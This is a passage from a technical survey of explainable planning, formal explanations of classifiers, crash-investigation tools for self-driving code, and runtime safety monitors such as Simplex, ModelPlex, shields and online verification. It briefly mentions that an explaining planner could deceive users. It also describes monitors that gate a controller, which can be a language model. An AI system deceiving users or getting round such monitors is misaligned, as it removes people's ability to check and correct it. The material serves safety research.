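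The planner finds such explanations by searching through possible corrections, starting from the user's model. At each step it has to find the best plan in the updated model, which makes the search slow. On one block-stacking task, the search took 18 seconds when the two models differed in three places and almost two hours when they differed in ten. The explanations could be much shorter than the full list of differences. Block-stacking tasks with ten differences needed two or three corrections, while logistics tasks with five differences needed four or all five.

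The method assumes that the planner knows what the user believes, and that the user can work out optimal plans as well as the planner can. Krarup and colleagues assume neither. Their users only need to know the names of the actions and objects, and can ask about whatever seems odd.

### Goals that conflict

Operators often want a plan to achieve more goals than time or energy allows, and then ask why it leaves a particular one out. Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues proposed a method for answering such questions in 2020, and *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) presents a tool based on it. Users list the properties they want a plan to have, which can be goals or conditions on how the plan unfolds, such as delivering one package before another. The planner then looks for minimal unsolvable sets of these properties. No plan satisfies every property in such a set, but if the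 user gives up any one of them, some plan satisfies the rest.

Suppose again that both routes are certain, and that the rover must return with its sample on three units. Its operators have three further wishes: to take the ridge on the way out, to take the ridge on the way home, and to finish with one unit left. The rover can satisfy any one of these wishes, but no two together, because taking the ridge both ways needs four units and taking it in one direction uses all three. Each pair of wishes is therefore a minimal unsolvable set.

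The rover plans to return along the ridge. If an operator asks why it doesn't keep a unit in reserve, the program checks whether that wish conflicts with those the plan already satisfies. It finds that keeping a unit would mean giving up the ridge on the way home. This applies to every possible plan, so the explanation doesn't depend on which alternative the planner finds.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to questions such as "how can I achieve this?" To answer them, the program computes minimal correction sets, the smallest sets of wishes whose removal makes the rest achievable. A correction set must include at least one wish from every conflict. The rover's operators have to drop two of their three wishes, but can choose which. In larger tasks the number of sets can grow exponentially. One task with 19 goals had 224 conflicts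 and 313 correction sets, far too many to read out to a user.

### Why an activity is missing from a Mars schedule

Engineers working on NASA's Perseverance rover had a practical reason to explain why goals were missing from a plan. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes Crosscheck, a tool for the science planners who submit the rover's activities to an automatic scheduler. The rover's processor is too slow for a more thorough search, so the scheduler places activities in order of priority and never moves one once it has placed it. It may therefore leave out an activity that would have fitted if it had placed an earlier one differently.

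Crosscheck analyzes a missing activity in two stages. It reruns the scheduler with shorter versions of the priority list until it finds the earliest point where the activity no longer fits. Then it lists the times that satisfy each of the activity's constraints and searches for the smallest combination of constraints with no time in common. For example, the activity might have to start before 10:00 but also wait for one that ends at 11:00. The planners can then extend the permitted hours or move the other activity. In realistic plans, these combinations never contained more than three constraints.

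If suitable times exist but the activity still doesn't fit, the cause may be energy, peak power, heating or the rover's sleep schedule. Crosscheck reports which one. If the cause is energy, it also lists the activities that had used the most energy up to that time.

These results resemble Eifler's conflicts but support a weaker conclusion. A minimal unsolvable set shows that no plan can satisfy all its members, whereas Crosscheck shows only why this scheduler failed, given the activities it had already placed. That is still what the planners need to know, because they need this scheduler to place their activities.

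Agrawal and colleagues tested Crosscheck with its intended users every week during development. The planners could usually tell what to change from the tool's notes alone, though people without a background in scheduling found some of the terms unfamiliar. The team reports no measurements and was writing before the rover's planned landing in February 2021, so these sessions can't show whether the tool improved the mission's schedules.

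### Language models in front of the planner

Crosscheck's users had to learn its vocabulary, and lay people in a pilot study by Fouilhé and colleagues often struggled to think of questions. The team therefore put a language model between the user and the planner. The model suggests questions, translates the user's own questions into a formal question type and a set of goals, and puts the formal answer into words. For example, "Do I have the time to buy shoes?" becomes a query about whether the plan can include the shopping goal. A separate program computes the conflicts and corrections.

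The team divides the work this way because it considers language models unreliable at complex planning. That argument may be getting weaker, since one of the papers the team cites is called *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. There is still a good reason to leave the content to a planner. A claim that two goals can't both be achieved is a claim about every possible plan. A planner can establish it by search, while a fluent sentence from a language model gives the user nothing to check.

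The team tested the system on 131 people recruited online, who had 15 minutes to plan a parent's afternoon by choosing among the task's 19 goals. Each goal was worth points, and the best possible plan scored 27. One group picked questions from a menu and received answers built from templates. The other used the language model, GPT-4.1-mini.

| Result | Menu and templates (65 people) | Language model (66 people) |
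|---|---|---|
| Average score | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| People who reached the best score | 9 | 10 |
| Average number of questions asked | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The difference in scores was not statistically significant, but the language-model group rated its explanations as significantly more helpful. Within that group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, though this may only be because more motivated people did both.

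The team found that the language model had translated 91 of 100 questions correctly. In most of the other nine, the model asked for unnecessary clarification or treated the question as a follow-up and answered without consulting the program that computes conflicts. The planner's guarantee covers the formal answers but not the model's summaries of them, which are what the user reads, and the team did not measure whether those summaries were accurate.

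### True explanations that mislead

An explanation can be true and still leave out something the user needs. After learning that each move uses one unit, the rover's operator still doesn't know that the battery may reach 0 only at Base. The operator might next ask the rover to fetch a sample along the ridge and spend the night at Ridge, which takes three moves and would break that rule.

In a similar case from Chakraborti and colleagues, a robot called Fetch must tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives, and tucking the arm also makes it crouch. For a user who knows none of this, the shortest explanation for the tuck is that driving requires it. If the user later learns that driving also requires crouching, the plan looks wrong to them again, because it contains no separate crouching step.

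The team's remedy is a "monotonic" explanation, which remains sufficient whatever else the user learns about the planner's model. On the block-stacking tasks, these explanations needed three to five corrections instead of two or three, and took between 5 and 18 minutes to compute instead of about two minutes or less. The team also defends leaving things out, noting that doctors tell patients less than they tell colleagues. But the number of corrections is a crude guide to which explanation a person needs. According to the survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a task can have several minimal explanations, and users value them differently even when they are formally equivalent.

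A more serious worry is that an explanation may persuade people to accept a bad plan. In model reconciliation, every correction moves the user's model towards the planner's. If the user is right and the planner is wrong, a correction can replace a true belief with a false one. Chakraborti's team acknowledges that the user could instead correct the planner through dialogue, but the team's algorithms don't include this. The team also warns that a planner allowed to offer corrections that contradict its own model could deceive people.

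Contrastive questions give users some protection against poor plans, because the answers can show a plan's weaknesses as well as justify it. When Krarup and colleagues added random constraints to their harder tasks, the planner often found a better plan than its original, because the constraints steered it away from unpromising parts of the search. A user who asks why the planner didn't choose an alternative may therefore find that the alternative is better.

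It is harder to establish whether people understand more. Krarup's team asked 20 volunteers to study the warehouse plan. All of them could ask questions and see alternative plans, but only half saw the differences and costs highlighted. That half gave a median satisfaction rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for the others. The reported p-value is about one in ten million, but the calculation appears to treat every questionnaire answer as independent, which overstates the evidence from two groups of ten. The study also measured satisfaction, not understanding, and it had no group without alternative plans, so it can't show how much those plans helped.

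Several participants wanted reasons as well as a comparison. One asked for explanations "showing the logic behind the reason that a specific action has been decided". In the warehouse example, the two plans show a delay of 3.5 minutes, but users have to work out for themselves that Jerry was waiting for Tom.

The afternoon-planning study supports the worry about persuasion, because people who used the language model felt better helped but did not plan significantly better. However, a 2022 study by Eifler and others, also about a parent's afternoon, found that explanations of goal conflicts were more effective than no explanations. Fouilhé and colleagues cite this result as their reason for not including a group without explanations in their 2026 study. They expect experts to ask more complex questions than their lay participants did, but have not yet tested the system with experts.

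## Investigating a single decision with solvers and decision models

A planner can explain a plan by producing alternatives to it. But after a crash, investigators may have only the program or network that made the decision and a log of what the system perceived. They can still ask which facts guaranteed the decision and what the system would have done in other circumstances. They can also ask whether it behaved like a system that was trying to cause the harm, although the answer is open to dispute.

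### The facts that guarantee a decision

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) defines an explanation as a set of input facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are. The set is minimal if removing any one fact would lose the guarantee. As in the network checks, a solver tests a set by looking for a counterexample, which in this case is an input with the same facts but a different decision.

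A car follows the rule "brake if a pedestrian is present, or if there is an obstacle and the speed is high". It brakes in a situation described by four facts: the road is dark, there is an obstacle, the speed is high, and no pedestrian is present. The deletion algorithm starts with all four facts and tests them one at a time. It lets the tested fact be true or false and uses the solver to check whether the car could fail to brake. If the car must still brake, the algorithm drops the fact permanently. Otherwise it keeps the fact.

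| Fact tested | Facts still fixed | Could the car fail to brake? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is dark | Obstacle, high speed, no pedestrian | No | Drop |
| There is an obstacle | High speed, no pedestrian | Yes, if the road is clear | Keep |
| The speed is high | Obstacle, no pedestrian | Yes, at low speed | Keep |
| There is no pedestrian | Obstacle, high speed | No | Drop |

The explanation is therefore "obstacle and high speed". It excludes darkness, which the rule never uses, and the absence of a pedestrian, because a pedestrian would only have given the car another reason to brake.

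One pass over the facts is enough, with one solver call per fact. Dropping more facts can't rule out a counterexample, so a fact that the algorithm has kept can't become unnecessary later.

The order of the tests can change the answer. If a pedestrian had also been on the road, "pedestrian" and "obstacle and high speed" would both be minimal explanations. The algorithm would return "pedestrian" if it tested the pedestrian last, and "obstacle and high speed" if it tested the pedestrian first. Finding the smallest explanation is much harder and can take exponentially many solver calls.

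Ignatiev's team tried the method on small neural networks with 9 to 32 inputs and a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. The solver, an optimiser for linear constraints, took less than a second on average to find an explanation. However, the minimal explanations kept about 60% of the inputs, and even the smallest ones kept about 53%.

Images were even harder to explain. For networks that distinguished between two handwritten digits, an explanation took about 53 seconds and contained about 64% of the 784 pixels. When the algorithm tested pixels from the top left to the bottom right, it discarded the top of the image and kept the bottom. Ignatiev and colleagues concede that such an explanation may be logically correct but give a person no useful hint. Testing the pixels farthest from the centre first gave more readable results.

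### Errors in popular explanations

Faster methods are more common, but they have no guarantees. LIME makes many small changes to an input, observes the outputs, and fits a simple model that shows which features matter most near that input. SHAP also fits a simple model around one input. Anchor looks for a short rule where similar inputs that satisfy it almost always get the same output.

In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) used the solver Z3 to check LIME and Anchor explanations, but not SHAP, for boosted trees. These models add up the scores from many small decision trees and choose the class with the highest total.

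In a simple example, a model classified a pit viper as a reptile. Anchor explained this by the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad in the same dataset also lacks all four, but the model classified it as an amphibian. The solver repaired the explanation by finding six facts that guarantee the model will classify an animal as a reptile: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

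The researchers then checked explanations for five datasets about people's incomes, loans, credit and criminal records. An explanation was "wrong" if some possible input matched all its facts but received a different classification. It was "too long" if its facts guaranteed the classification but at least one of them was unnecessary.

| Dataset | LIME: wrong | Anchor: wrong | LIME: too long | Anchor: too long |
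|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 61.3% | 80.5% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| Lending | 24.0% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Recidivism | 94.1% | 99.4% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| COMPAS | 71.9% | 84.4% | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| German credit | 85.3% | 99.7% | 14.6% | 0.2% |

One defence of these methods is that they are only meant to describe a model's behaviour close to one input. Ignatiev and colleagues accept this, and say it is therefore unsurprising that most of the explanations fail over the whole range of inputs. The test is also strict, because a single counterexample makes an explanation wrong, even if no real person has that combination of features. LIME is at a further disadvantage because it only ranks features by influence, while the test requires the top few to guarantee the result, which is a stronger claim.

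The rates therefore show that Anchor's rules aren't guarantees, not that it misleads users about similar cases 99% of the time. Not every counterexample is far-fetched, since the toad was a real entry in the dataset.

*OptiLIME* (2020), which proposes an improved version of LIME, names instability as the method's main weakness. LIME's explanations also depend heavily on the kernel width, a setting that controls how much weight distant samples receive. OptiLIME chooses this setting automatically and reports how stable and accurate the local model is. This makes the explanations more consistent, but they can still have counterexamples.

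The guaranteed explanations are longer and take more time to compute. On the German credit data, Anchor's rules averaged 2.2 facts, while the minimal explanations averaged 9.0 of a possible 21. Anchor took about 0.4 seconds to produce a rule, and the solver took another eight seconds on average to repair one.

### VeriX and small changes to an image

A guarantee that covers every possible input can be too demanding for camera images, since it must hold even if the unexplained pixels turn into random noise. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, limit the changes instead. Let A be the set of pixels in the explanation, and let x′ be any image that matches the original x on A and differs from it by at most ε in every other pixel. A is a valid explanation if, for every such x′:

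|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ

Here f is the network's output. If the network picks a class, δ is 0 and the class must stay the same. If the output is a number, δ is the largest change the user will accept.

VeriX uses the deletion algorithm, with a neural-network verifier in place of a general solver. In an example with nine pixels, it first lets pixel 1 vary by ε and proves that the output cannot change. It then does the same for pixels 1 and 2 together, and for pixels 1, 2 and 3. When it also lets pixel 4 vary, the verifier finds an image that changes the output, so VeriX adds pixel 4 to the explanation and fixes it at its original value. The final explanation consists of pixels 4, 5 and 8, and the other six can all vary at once without changing the output.

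For each pixel in the explanation, VeriX also shows the user the counterexample that led it to include that pixel, a slightly altered image that would have changed the network's decision. To keep explanations short, VeriX begins with the pixels to which the output is least sensitive.

The explanations can include the absence of a feature. For a handwritten 2, VeriX selected parts of the white stroke and some of the black background. The network's answer depended on that background being black, because white pixels on the left or in the middle could have made the digit a 0 or a 3.

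Wu and colleagues also applied VeriX to a network for aircraft taxiing. An engineer would want the explanation for a steering decision to include the taxiway markings. If the explanation consisted mainly of pixels from the grass or sky, the decision might be correct for a bad reason, and the network might fail at another airport.

The result depends on ε. If no change of size ε can alter the output, the explanation is empty, and the user has to try a larger value.

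### Questioning a car's code after a crash

In explanations of this kind, the algorithm chooses which facts to vary, but an investigator usually has particular questions in mind. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) presents soid, a tool that lets the investigator put those questions to the decision program itself and get answers, much as a lawyer questions a driver in court.

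Their example is a crash at a junction. A self-driving car without right of way perceives that a car approaching from the left is signalling a right turn. It pulls out, the other car goes straight on, and they collide. The self-driving car is at fault, but its reason for moving could affect the penalty. The log is consistent with three kinds of car:

- A standard car expected the other car to turn.
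- An impatient car moved without regard to the risk.
- A pathological car looks for chances to cause a crash while appearing to drive normally, perhaps for insurance fraud.

To ask a question, the investigator takes the program's inputs at the moment of the decision from the log and changes one or more of them to a new value or a range of values. The investigator can ask whether the program "might" make a certain decision, meaning in at least one of the resulting situations, or whether it "would", meaning in all of them. The tool excludes the situation that actually occurred, so the answer covers only alternatives to it.

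Soid then uses symbolic execution, which runs the program with symbols in place of the unknown values. Suppose the braking rule counts speeds above 50 km/h as high, and the investigator leaves the speed s unknown, with an obstacle ahead and no pedestrian. The test "is s above 50?" could then go either way, so the tool follows both paths and records "s > 50, brakes" for one and "s ≤ 50, continues" for the other. The investigator can now use Z3 to check claims about all speeds at once. For the claim that the car would have braked at every speed, Z3 returns a counterexample such as s = 40.

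The researchers trained three versions of a simulated car, each with a different reward. They penalised the standard car heavily for crashes, rewarded the impatient one only for speed, and rewarded the pathological one mainly for crashing. All three used the same code except for the trained part.

| Question | Standard | Impatient | Pathological | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the car move? | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4.2 seconds |
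| Might it have stayed still if the other car had signalled differently? | Yes | No | No | 7.7 to 7.8 seconds |
| Might it have stayed still with a different signal or position of the other car? | Yes | No | Yes | 139 to 280 seconds |

The standard car's decision depended on the signal, and the impatient car moved in every situation tested. The pathological car ignored the signal but sometimes waited, depending on where the other car was.

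These answers distinguish the three cars, but they are weaker evidence of a trap than a "yes" to the question the researchers first proposed, which was whether the car would have waited if it had arrived first and the other car was not signalling, perhaps to lure the other car into its path. They expected "yes" only from the pathological car. The question in the last row is only whether at least one combination of position and signal would have kept the car still, and the answer for the standard car is also "yes". The team had also trained the cars to differ, so the experiment doesn't show how well an investigator would do with a car whose aims were unknown.

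Analysis times depend mainly on which inputs the investigator leaves open. Allowing any turn signal gave three paths through the program. Allowing a range of positions as well gave 19 paths and made the analysis roughly 20 to 30 times slower. Adding an irrelevant third car created no new paths, but the total time rose to about 17 seconds.

Soid analyses the whole program, so it can consider faults outside the trained part. In a second test, a program calculated body mass index from pounds and inches, although its decision tree expected kilograms and metres. The tree was correct, so a method that examined only the tree would have missed the cause of a patient's wrong "low risk" result. Soid established in four seconds that the program would have reported "high risk" for some other weight.

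The method requires the decision program, an accurate log, and assurance that the same program was running at the time of the crash. The 2023 version handles only programs without randomness and does not support deep neural networks. It can show that a car would have waited, but not whether waiting would have prevented the crash, because it has no model of what the other driver would have done next.

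### How close a policy came to maximising the harm

To include the consequences, *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) models the car and its surroundings as a Markov decision process. The investigator defines the harm as a set of states, such as all states where the car hits a pedestrian. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) restates the method and writes such events as logical combinations of basic facts.

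A probabilistic model checker then calculates three probabilities for each state s. P_π(s) is the probability that the car's own policy leads to the harm, and P_min(s) and P_max(s) are the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy could produce. The intention quotient is:

ρ(s) = (P_π(s) − P_min(s)) / (P_max(s) − P_min(s))

The quotient is 0 if the policy avoids the harm as well as any policy could, and 1 if no policy could make the harm more likely. The denominator, P_max(s) − P_min(s), is the scope of agency. If it is small, the harm was about equally likely whatever the car did, so the quotient is not very informative.

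For a sequence of states, the method averages the scope of agency. It also averages the quotients, weighting each by the state's scope, which is the same as dividing the sum of the numerators by the sum of the denominators.

The rover with three battery units shows why both the quotient and the scope of agency matter. The harm here is getting stranded, and we consider only policies that can bring the sample home. The safest of these strand the rover with probability 0.1. The policy that takes the steep route both ways has the highest probability, 0.19, so its quotient at Base is (0.19 − 0.1) / (0.19 − 0.1) = 1. That suggests an intention to strand the rover, although the steep route may have been chosen only to save battery. The scope of agency is only 0.09, which is too small for the method to support a conclusion.

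### The car and the pedestrian

The team's main example is a car that hits a pedestrian at a crossing on a slippery road, where a parked truck had blocked the car's view. The model has about 120,000 states, which describe the car's position and speed, the pedestrian's position, and fixed conditions such as the state of the road. The car can brake, accelerate or coast, and each action's effect on its speed is partly random.

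The comparison leaves out policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. Without this restriction, the benchmark for safety would be a car that never moved. The definition of a collision appears to contain a misprint, because it requires the car and pedestrian to be within five metres of each other along the road *or* across it. The intended word is probably "and", since the definition as written would count a car as hitting anyone in its lane, however far away.

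The researchers drew no conclusion unless the scope of agency was at least 0.5. When it was, they counted a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intentional behaviour and a quotient of 0.25 or less as evidence against it. For the actual crash, the quotient was 0.73 and the scope only 0.18, so the result was inconclusive.

The method then generated similar scenarios that also ended in a collision, adding five at a time. It varied where the road was slippery and by how much, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was there. With 20 scenarios added to the original, the average quotient was 0.84 and the average scope reached 0.50, enough for a finding of intentional behaviour. The analysis took a little over five minutes.

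The team also compared this car with two others in the same situation:

| Car | Scenarios examined | Quotient | Scope of agency | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intentional behaviour |
| Second | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | No conclusion |
| Third | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence of non-intentional behaviour |

The finding about the first car rests almost entirely on hypothetical crashes. In the real crash, the best and worst policies differed by an average of only 18 percentage points, so the car had little chance to affect the outcome. The added scenarios may show that its policy is dangerous in general, but they do not show that the policy made much difference in the real crash. A court might treat those as separate matters.

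### Whether the quotient measures intent

Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only "incomplete evidence" of intent, partly because their method can't establish what the car believed. On the philosophical account they use, an agent that intends an outcome must believe that its actions are a good way to bring it about. A car that failed to detect the pedestrian might drive exactly like one that was aiming at her, and would receive the same quotient. Scenarios without the truck help if the truck alone kept the car from detecting her, but a faulty camera would fail in those scenarios too.

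Even complete knowledge of the car's beliefs would not show whether it intended to crash, because recklessness can also produce a high quotient. Judson's impatient car had no reward for crashing, but it moved in every situation tested. If moving were also the surest way to hit someone, its quotient would be close to 1, the same as for a car that intended to crash. Conversely, a car that tried to hit people but was bad at it would have a low quotient.

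One defence of the approach is that courts cannot observe human intentions directly either. Judson and colleagues point out that courts infer a person's purpose from whether the person's actions fit it, and that the same standard could apply to a machine. They cite the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked".

This justifies using behaviour as evidence, but not treating one number as a verdict. The quotient also does not separate purpose from recklessness, as courts do. It is better understood as a measure of how far a policy fell short of the safest available one. That still helps an investigator, because a low scope of agency can show that no policy would have done much better. For a trained car, the reward function may be more direct evidence of purpose. For example, the pathological car's developer would find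 it hard to explain why the car was rewarded for crashing.

Judson's team also asks how a court should weigh apparent intent that comes from a software fault against documents showing that the developer wanted a safe car, but leaves the question to lawmakers. Both teams tested their methods on simulated cars, and both wrote in 2023 that the liability rules for autonomous systems were still undeveloped.

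To calculate the quotient for a real crash, an investigator would also need a reliable model of the scene, including how pedestrians behave and how well the brakes work on a wet or icy road. Each side in a lawsuit could propose its own model and dispute which policies to compare. Soid avoids these disputes because it needs only the code and the log, but its answers cover only what the car decides, not what happens afterward.

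## Checking each decision while the system runs

Soid and the intention quotient are used to examine a decision after it has caused harm, but a runtime monitor has to check a decision before it can cause harm, usually in well under a second.

### An unverified controller with a verified guard

Most designs have three parts. A main controller, which can be a neural network, a planner, a human pilot or a language model that issues tool calls, proposes an action. A monitor tests the action against a formal condition. The system carries out the action if it passes; otherwise a simpler fallback controller takes over, for example one that only brakes. Engineers call this the Simplex architecture, after a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues (it is unrelated to the simplex method behind Reluplex). They have to verify only the monitor and the fallback, so they can retrain the main controller without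 repeating the proof.

Choosing the condition to monitor is the hard part. A monitor for ordinary software can test the critical property itself and stop the program when the property fails. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, point out that this doesn't work for physical systems, because nobody can undo what has already happened. If cars must stay at least a foot apart, a monitor that measures only the gap may raise the alarm when a crash is already unavoidable. The monitor needs a stricter condition that guarantees the car can still keep its distance later.

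### When a car may still accelerate

Suppose a car is travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d. Every T seconds the controller chooses an acceleration of at most A, which stays fixed until the next choice. The fallback is to brake with deceleration b.

A braking car takes v/b seconds to stop and averages half its initial speed, so it travels v²/(2b). The car can still avoid the obstacle as long as this distance is at most d. If it first accelerates for T seconds, it covers vT + AT²/2 and reaches the speed v + AT, from which it must still be able to stop. The monitor therefore allows acceleration only if:

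vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b) ≤ d

A car travelling at v = 10 m/s that accelerates at A = 2 m/s² for T = 0.5 s covers 5 + 0.25 metres. It then needs 12.1 metres to stop when braking at b = 5 m/s², which brings the total to 17.35 metres. If an obstacle is 17 metres away, the monitor rejects acceleration, although the car could stop within 10 metres by braking immediately.

The car doesn't have to brake yet. With A = 0, the formula gives 15 metres as the distance needed to hold a steady speed. The obstacle is farther away than that, so the monitor allows it. Half a second later the obstacle is 12 metres away, and holding a steady speed fails the test too. If the controller still doesn't brake, the fallback does, and the car stops two metres short of the obstacle.

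The condition v²/(2b) ≤ d is an invariant, like the safe region in the ACAS X proof. Every action that the monitor allows preserves it, and so does braking, which reduces the stopping distance and the distance to the obstacle by the same amount. The car therefore never hits the obstacle, whatever the main controller proposes.

All this assumes that the brakes deliver 5 m/s². On a wet road where they deliver only 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 metres to stop. If it starts braking 12 metres from the obstacle, it hits it at 2 m/s, even though the monitor approved every earlier decision.

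### Deriving the monitor from a proof

An engineer can work out by hand the condition that each decision must meet to keep a car from hitting a wall. ModelPlex, a method that Mitsch and Platzer published in 2016, derives such conditions from a safety proof and also detects when observed behavior no longer fits the model.

The method starts with a model α of one control cycle, which here consists of the controller's choice followed by T seconds of motion. As in the ACAS X proof, engineers use the operator [α], "after every run of α", to prove the model safe. The monitor relies on a second operator. The formula ⟨α⟩q means that q is true after at least one run. If x stands for the values at one moment and x⁺ for the values at the next, the monitor has to check:

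⟨α⟩(x = x⁺)

If the model has at least one run that leads from the old values to the new ones, the safety proof already covers that change.

Before deployment, ModelPlex applies proof rules to the formula until only arithmetic on x and x⁺ remains, such as the braking inequality. On board, the monitor just inserts the numbers. Another tool, VeriPhy, can turn the arithmetic into verified machine code.

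Mitsch and Platzer illustrate the method with two aircraft flying at constant speed. The pilot of one can fly straight on or enter a circular holding pattern. Each option has its own inequality on the other aircraft's relative position and heading, and the monitor allows an option only if its inequality holds.

A model monitor can detect the wet road because it compares successive measurements as well as checking the controller's choice. In the model, half a second of braking slows the car from 10 to 7.5 m/s. The sensors show 8 m/s, which no run of the model can produce, so the monitor reports that the proof no longer applies. A monitor that checks only the controller's choice would miss this, because braking was the right choice. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) lists the check of the whole model and the proof that the monitor itself is correct as differences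 from Simplex monitors.

The alarm about the road is less useful than an alarm about the controller. Mitsch and Platzer prove that a suitable fallback preserves safety after a bad control choice, because the fallback replaces that choice before it reaches the brakes or the engine. A monitor can detect a model violation only from its physical effects. For this case, they prove that the system would have stayed safe if the fallback had acted from the start of the violation. On the wet road, the car has already lost half a second of proper braking by the time of the alarm, and its fallback can only keep braking.

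Real measurements never match a model exactly, so a monitor that required an exact match would raise constant false alarms. The method in the 2018 paper lets engineers specify limits for sensor error and for disturbances such as wheel slip. The monitor accepts a measurement if errors and disturbances within those limits could explain its difference from the model. Wider limits cause fewer false alarms, but engineers must prove the model safe for larger errors, so the car usually has to keep a greater distance.

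### Shields

If a model has finitely many states, a program can work out the permitted actions for every state in advance. The result is called a shield. It can give a learned policy a list of permitted actions to choose from, or replace a forbidden action with a permitted one. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues treat shielding as a form of runtime assurance.

For a model that lists possible outcomes without probabilities, the program works like this:

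1. It starts with all the states that satisfy the specification.
2. It removes each state in which every available action could lead outside the set.
3. It repeats step 2 until the set stops shrinking.
4. In each remaining state, it permits only the actions whose possible outcomes all lie in the set.

Every remaining state has at least one permitted action, so the system can stay in the set forever. Some specifications depend on the past, such as a rule that a car must wait three seconds at a stop line. For this rule, the program combines the model with an automaton that counts the seconds, much as SPIN runs an automaton in step with a program.

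This test is often too strict when almost every action carries some risk. A probabilistic shield treats the model as a Markov decision process (MDP). For each action, the program calculates the probability of failure if the safest decisions follow, and the shield blocks the action if that probability exceeds a chosen limit.

The rover with three battery units shows how hard it can be to choose the limit. Failure here means that the rover doesn't return with its sample. Even the best policy fails with probability 0.1, so a limit of zero would block every action at Base. A limit of 0.1 lets the rover take the steep route out. But at Crater, with the sample aboard and two units left, the steep route home also has a risk of 0.1, so the shield permits that too. A policy that takes the steep route both ways therefore passes each check but fails with probability 0.19.

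A relative limit works better here. Suppose the shield blocks any action whose risk is more than 0.05 above that of the safest action available. At Base no action is safer than the steep route, so the shield permits it. At Crater the ridge has no risk, so the shield blocks the steep route and the rover's overall risk stays at 10%. On a longer mission, though, the small extra risks that the shield permits could still add up.

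### Planning an escape before every move

Shields need a model analysed in advance, and no table could list every junction with every combination of cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Test driving can't cover them all either. Koschi (2021), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, cites an estimate that autonomous cars would have to drive 7.99 billion kilometres to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is 20% lower than human drivers'. That would take a thousand cars about 12 years of driving day and night at 75 km/h.

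Online verification analyses each traffic situation as the car meets it. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) reports test drives of an early version at Carnegie Mellon University. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) presents a version for urban traffic. That version's specification, "legal safety", requires that the car never collide with anyone who obeys the traffic rules. No car could meet a ban on all collisions, because another driver can always run into it from behind.

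Each cycle of the check has five steps:

1. The main planner proposes a path and speed for the next several seconds, usually based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. The program calculates every position that each of them could reach, allowing for measurement errors. It then removes positions that they could reach only by breaking certain rules, such as by reversing, leaving the road or speeding by more than a set factor.
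3. It checks that the first part of the proposed path avoids all the remaining positions.
4. It looks for a fail-safe manoeuvre that continues from there, also avoids those positions, and ends with the car stopped in a safe place, not in the middle of a junction.
5. If it succeeds in time, the car follows the new path. Otherwise the car continues on the last path that passed, which ends in its own fail-safe manoeuvre.

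The safety argument is by induction. The car starts parked, which is safe. In every cycle it follows either a new path that has passed the check or an older one, and both end in a safe stop. The published proof is a sketch that covers the car's position only at separate moments, and the paper refers to another method for handling control errors and the motion between those moments.

Leaving a traffic rule out of step 2 can't make the car unsafe, because the program then removes fewer positions and the car is more cautious than necessary. The guarantee fails only if someone breaks a rule that the program did include. In that case, the program adds the illegal behaviour to its prediction and looks for a new way out, but it may not find one.

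### Three scenes from real traffic

The team recorded traffic from a BMW and later ran the check on the recordings, replacing the real car with a simulated one. Koschi reprints the study with its additional results.

| Scene | Effect of the check |
|---|---|
| Left turn across oncoming cars and a cycle lane | Stopped the car before the junction until a cyclist had passed, then let it turn ahead of the oncoming cars |
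| Pedestrian who steps into the road while using a phone | Rejected three proposals in a row, so the car slowed down and let him cross |
| Lane change in front of a car coming from behind | Accepted every proposal, at first with a fail-safe manoeuvre back into the old lane |

A new cycle began every 0.6 seconds, and the calculations took 177 milliseconds on average.

The researchers also tried a planner that ignored all other traffic. The car still made the left turn safely, although it braked at up to 6 m/s² and stopped for just under two seconds. In the pedestrian scene, the check intervened repeatedly, but the car averaged 6.36 m/s, slightly faster than the 6.09 m/s with the ordinary planner.

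These results are less general than they look, because people in a recording can't react to the simulated car. The pedestrian scene also needed the researchers' help. They saw that the man was looking at his phone and relaxed the rule against jaywalking for him in advance. Under the standard rules, the program would have assumed he would stay on the pavement or at the very edge of the road until he turned to cross.

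### Justified and needless interventions

In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff tested the method in 127 drives with a real BMW. For some of them, they wrote a deliberately bad planner that aimed for random speeds and weaved from side to side. In one drive, the car accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy vehicle, and the fail-safe manoeuvre stopped it just in front. In another, it swerved onto the shoulder to avoid a simulated vehicle that cut in and braked hard. The car avoided a collision in all 127 drives. In their traffic study, each prediction took about 20 milliseconds and each fail-safe plan about 16.

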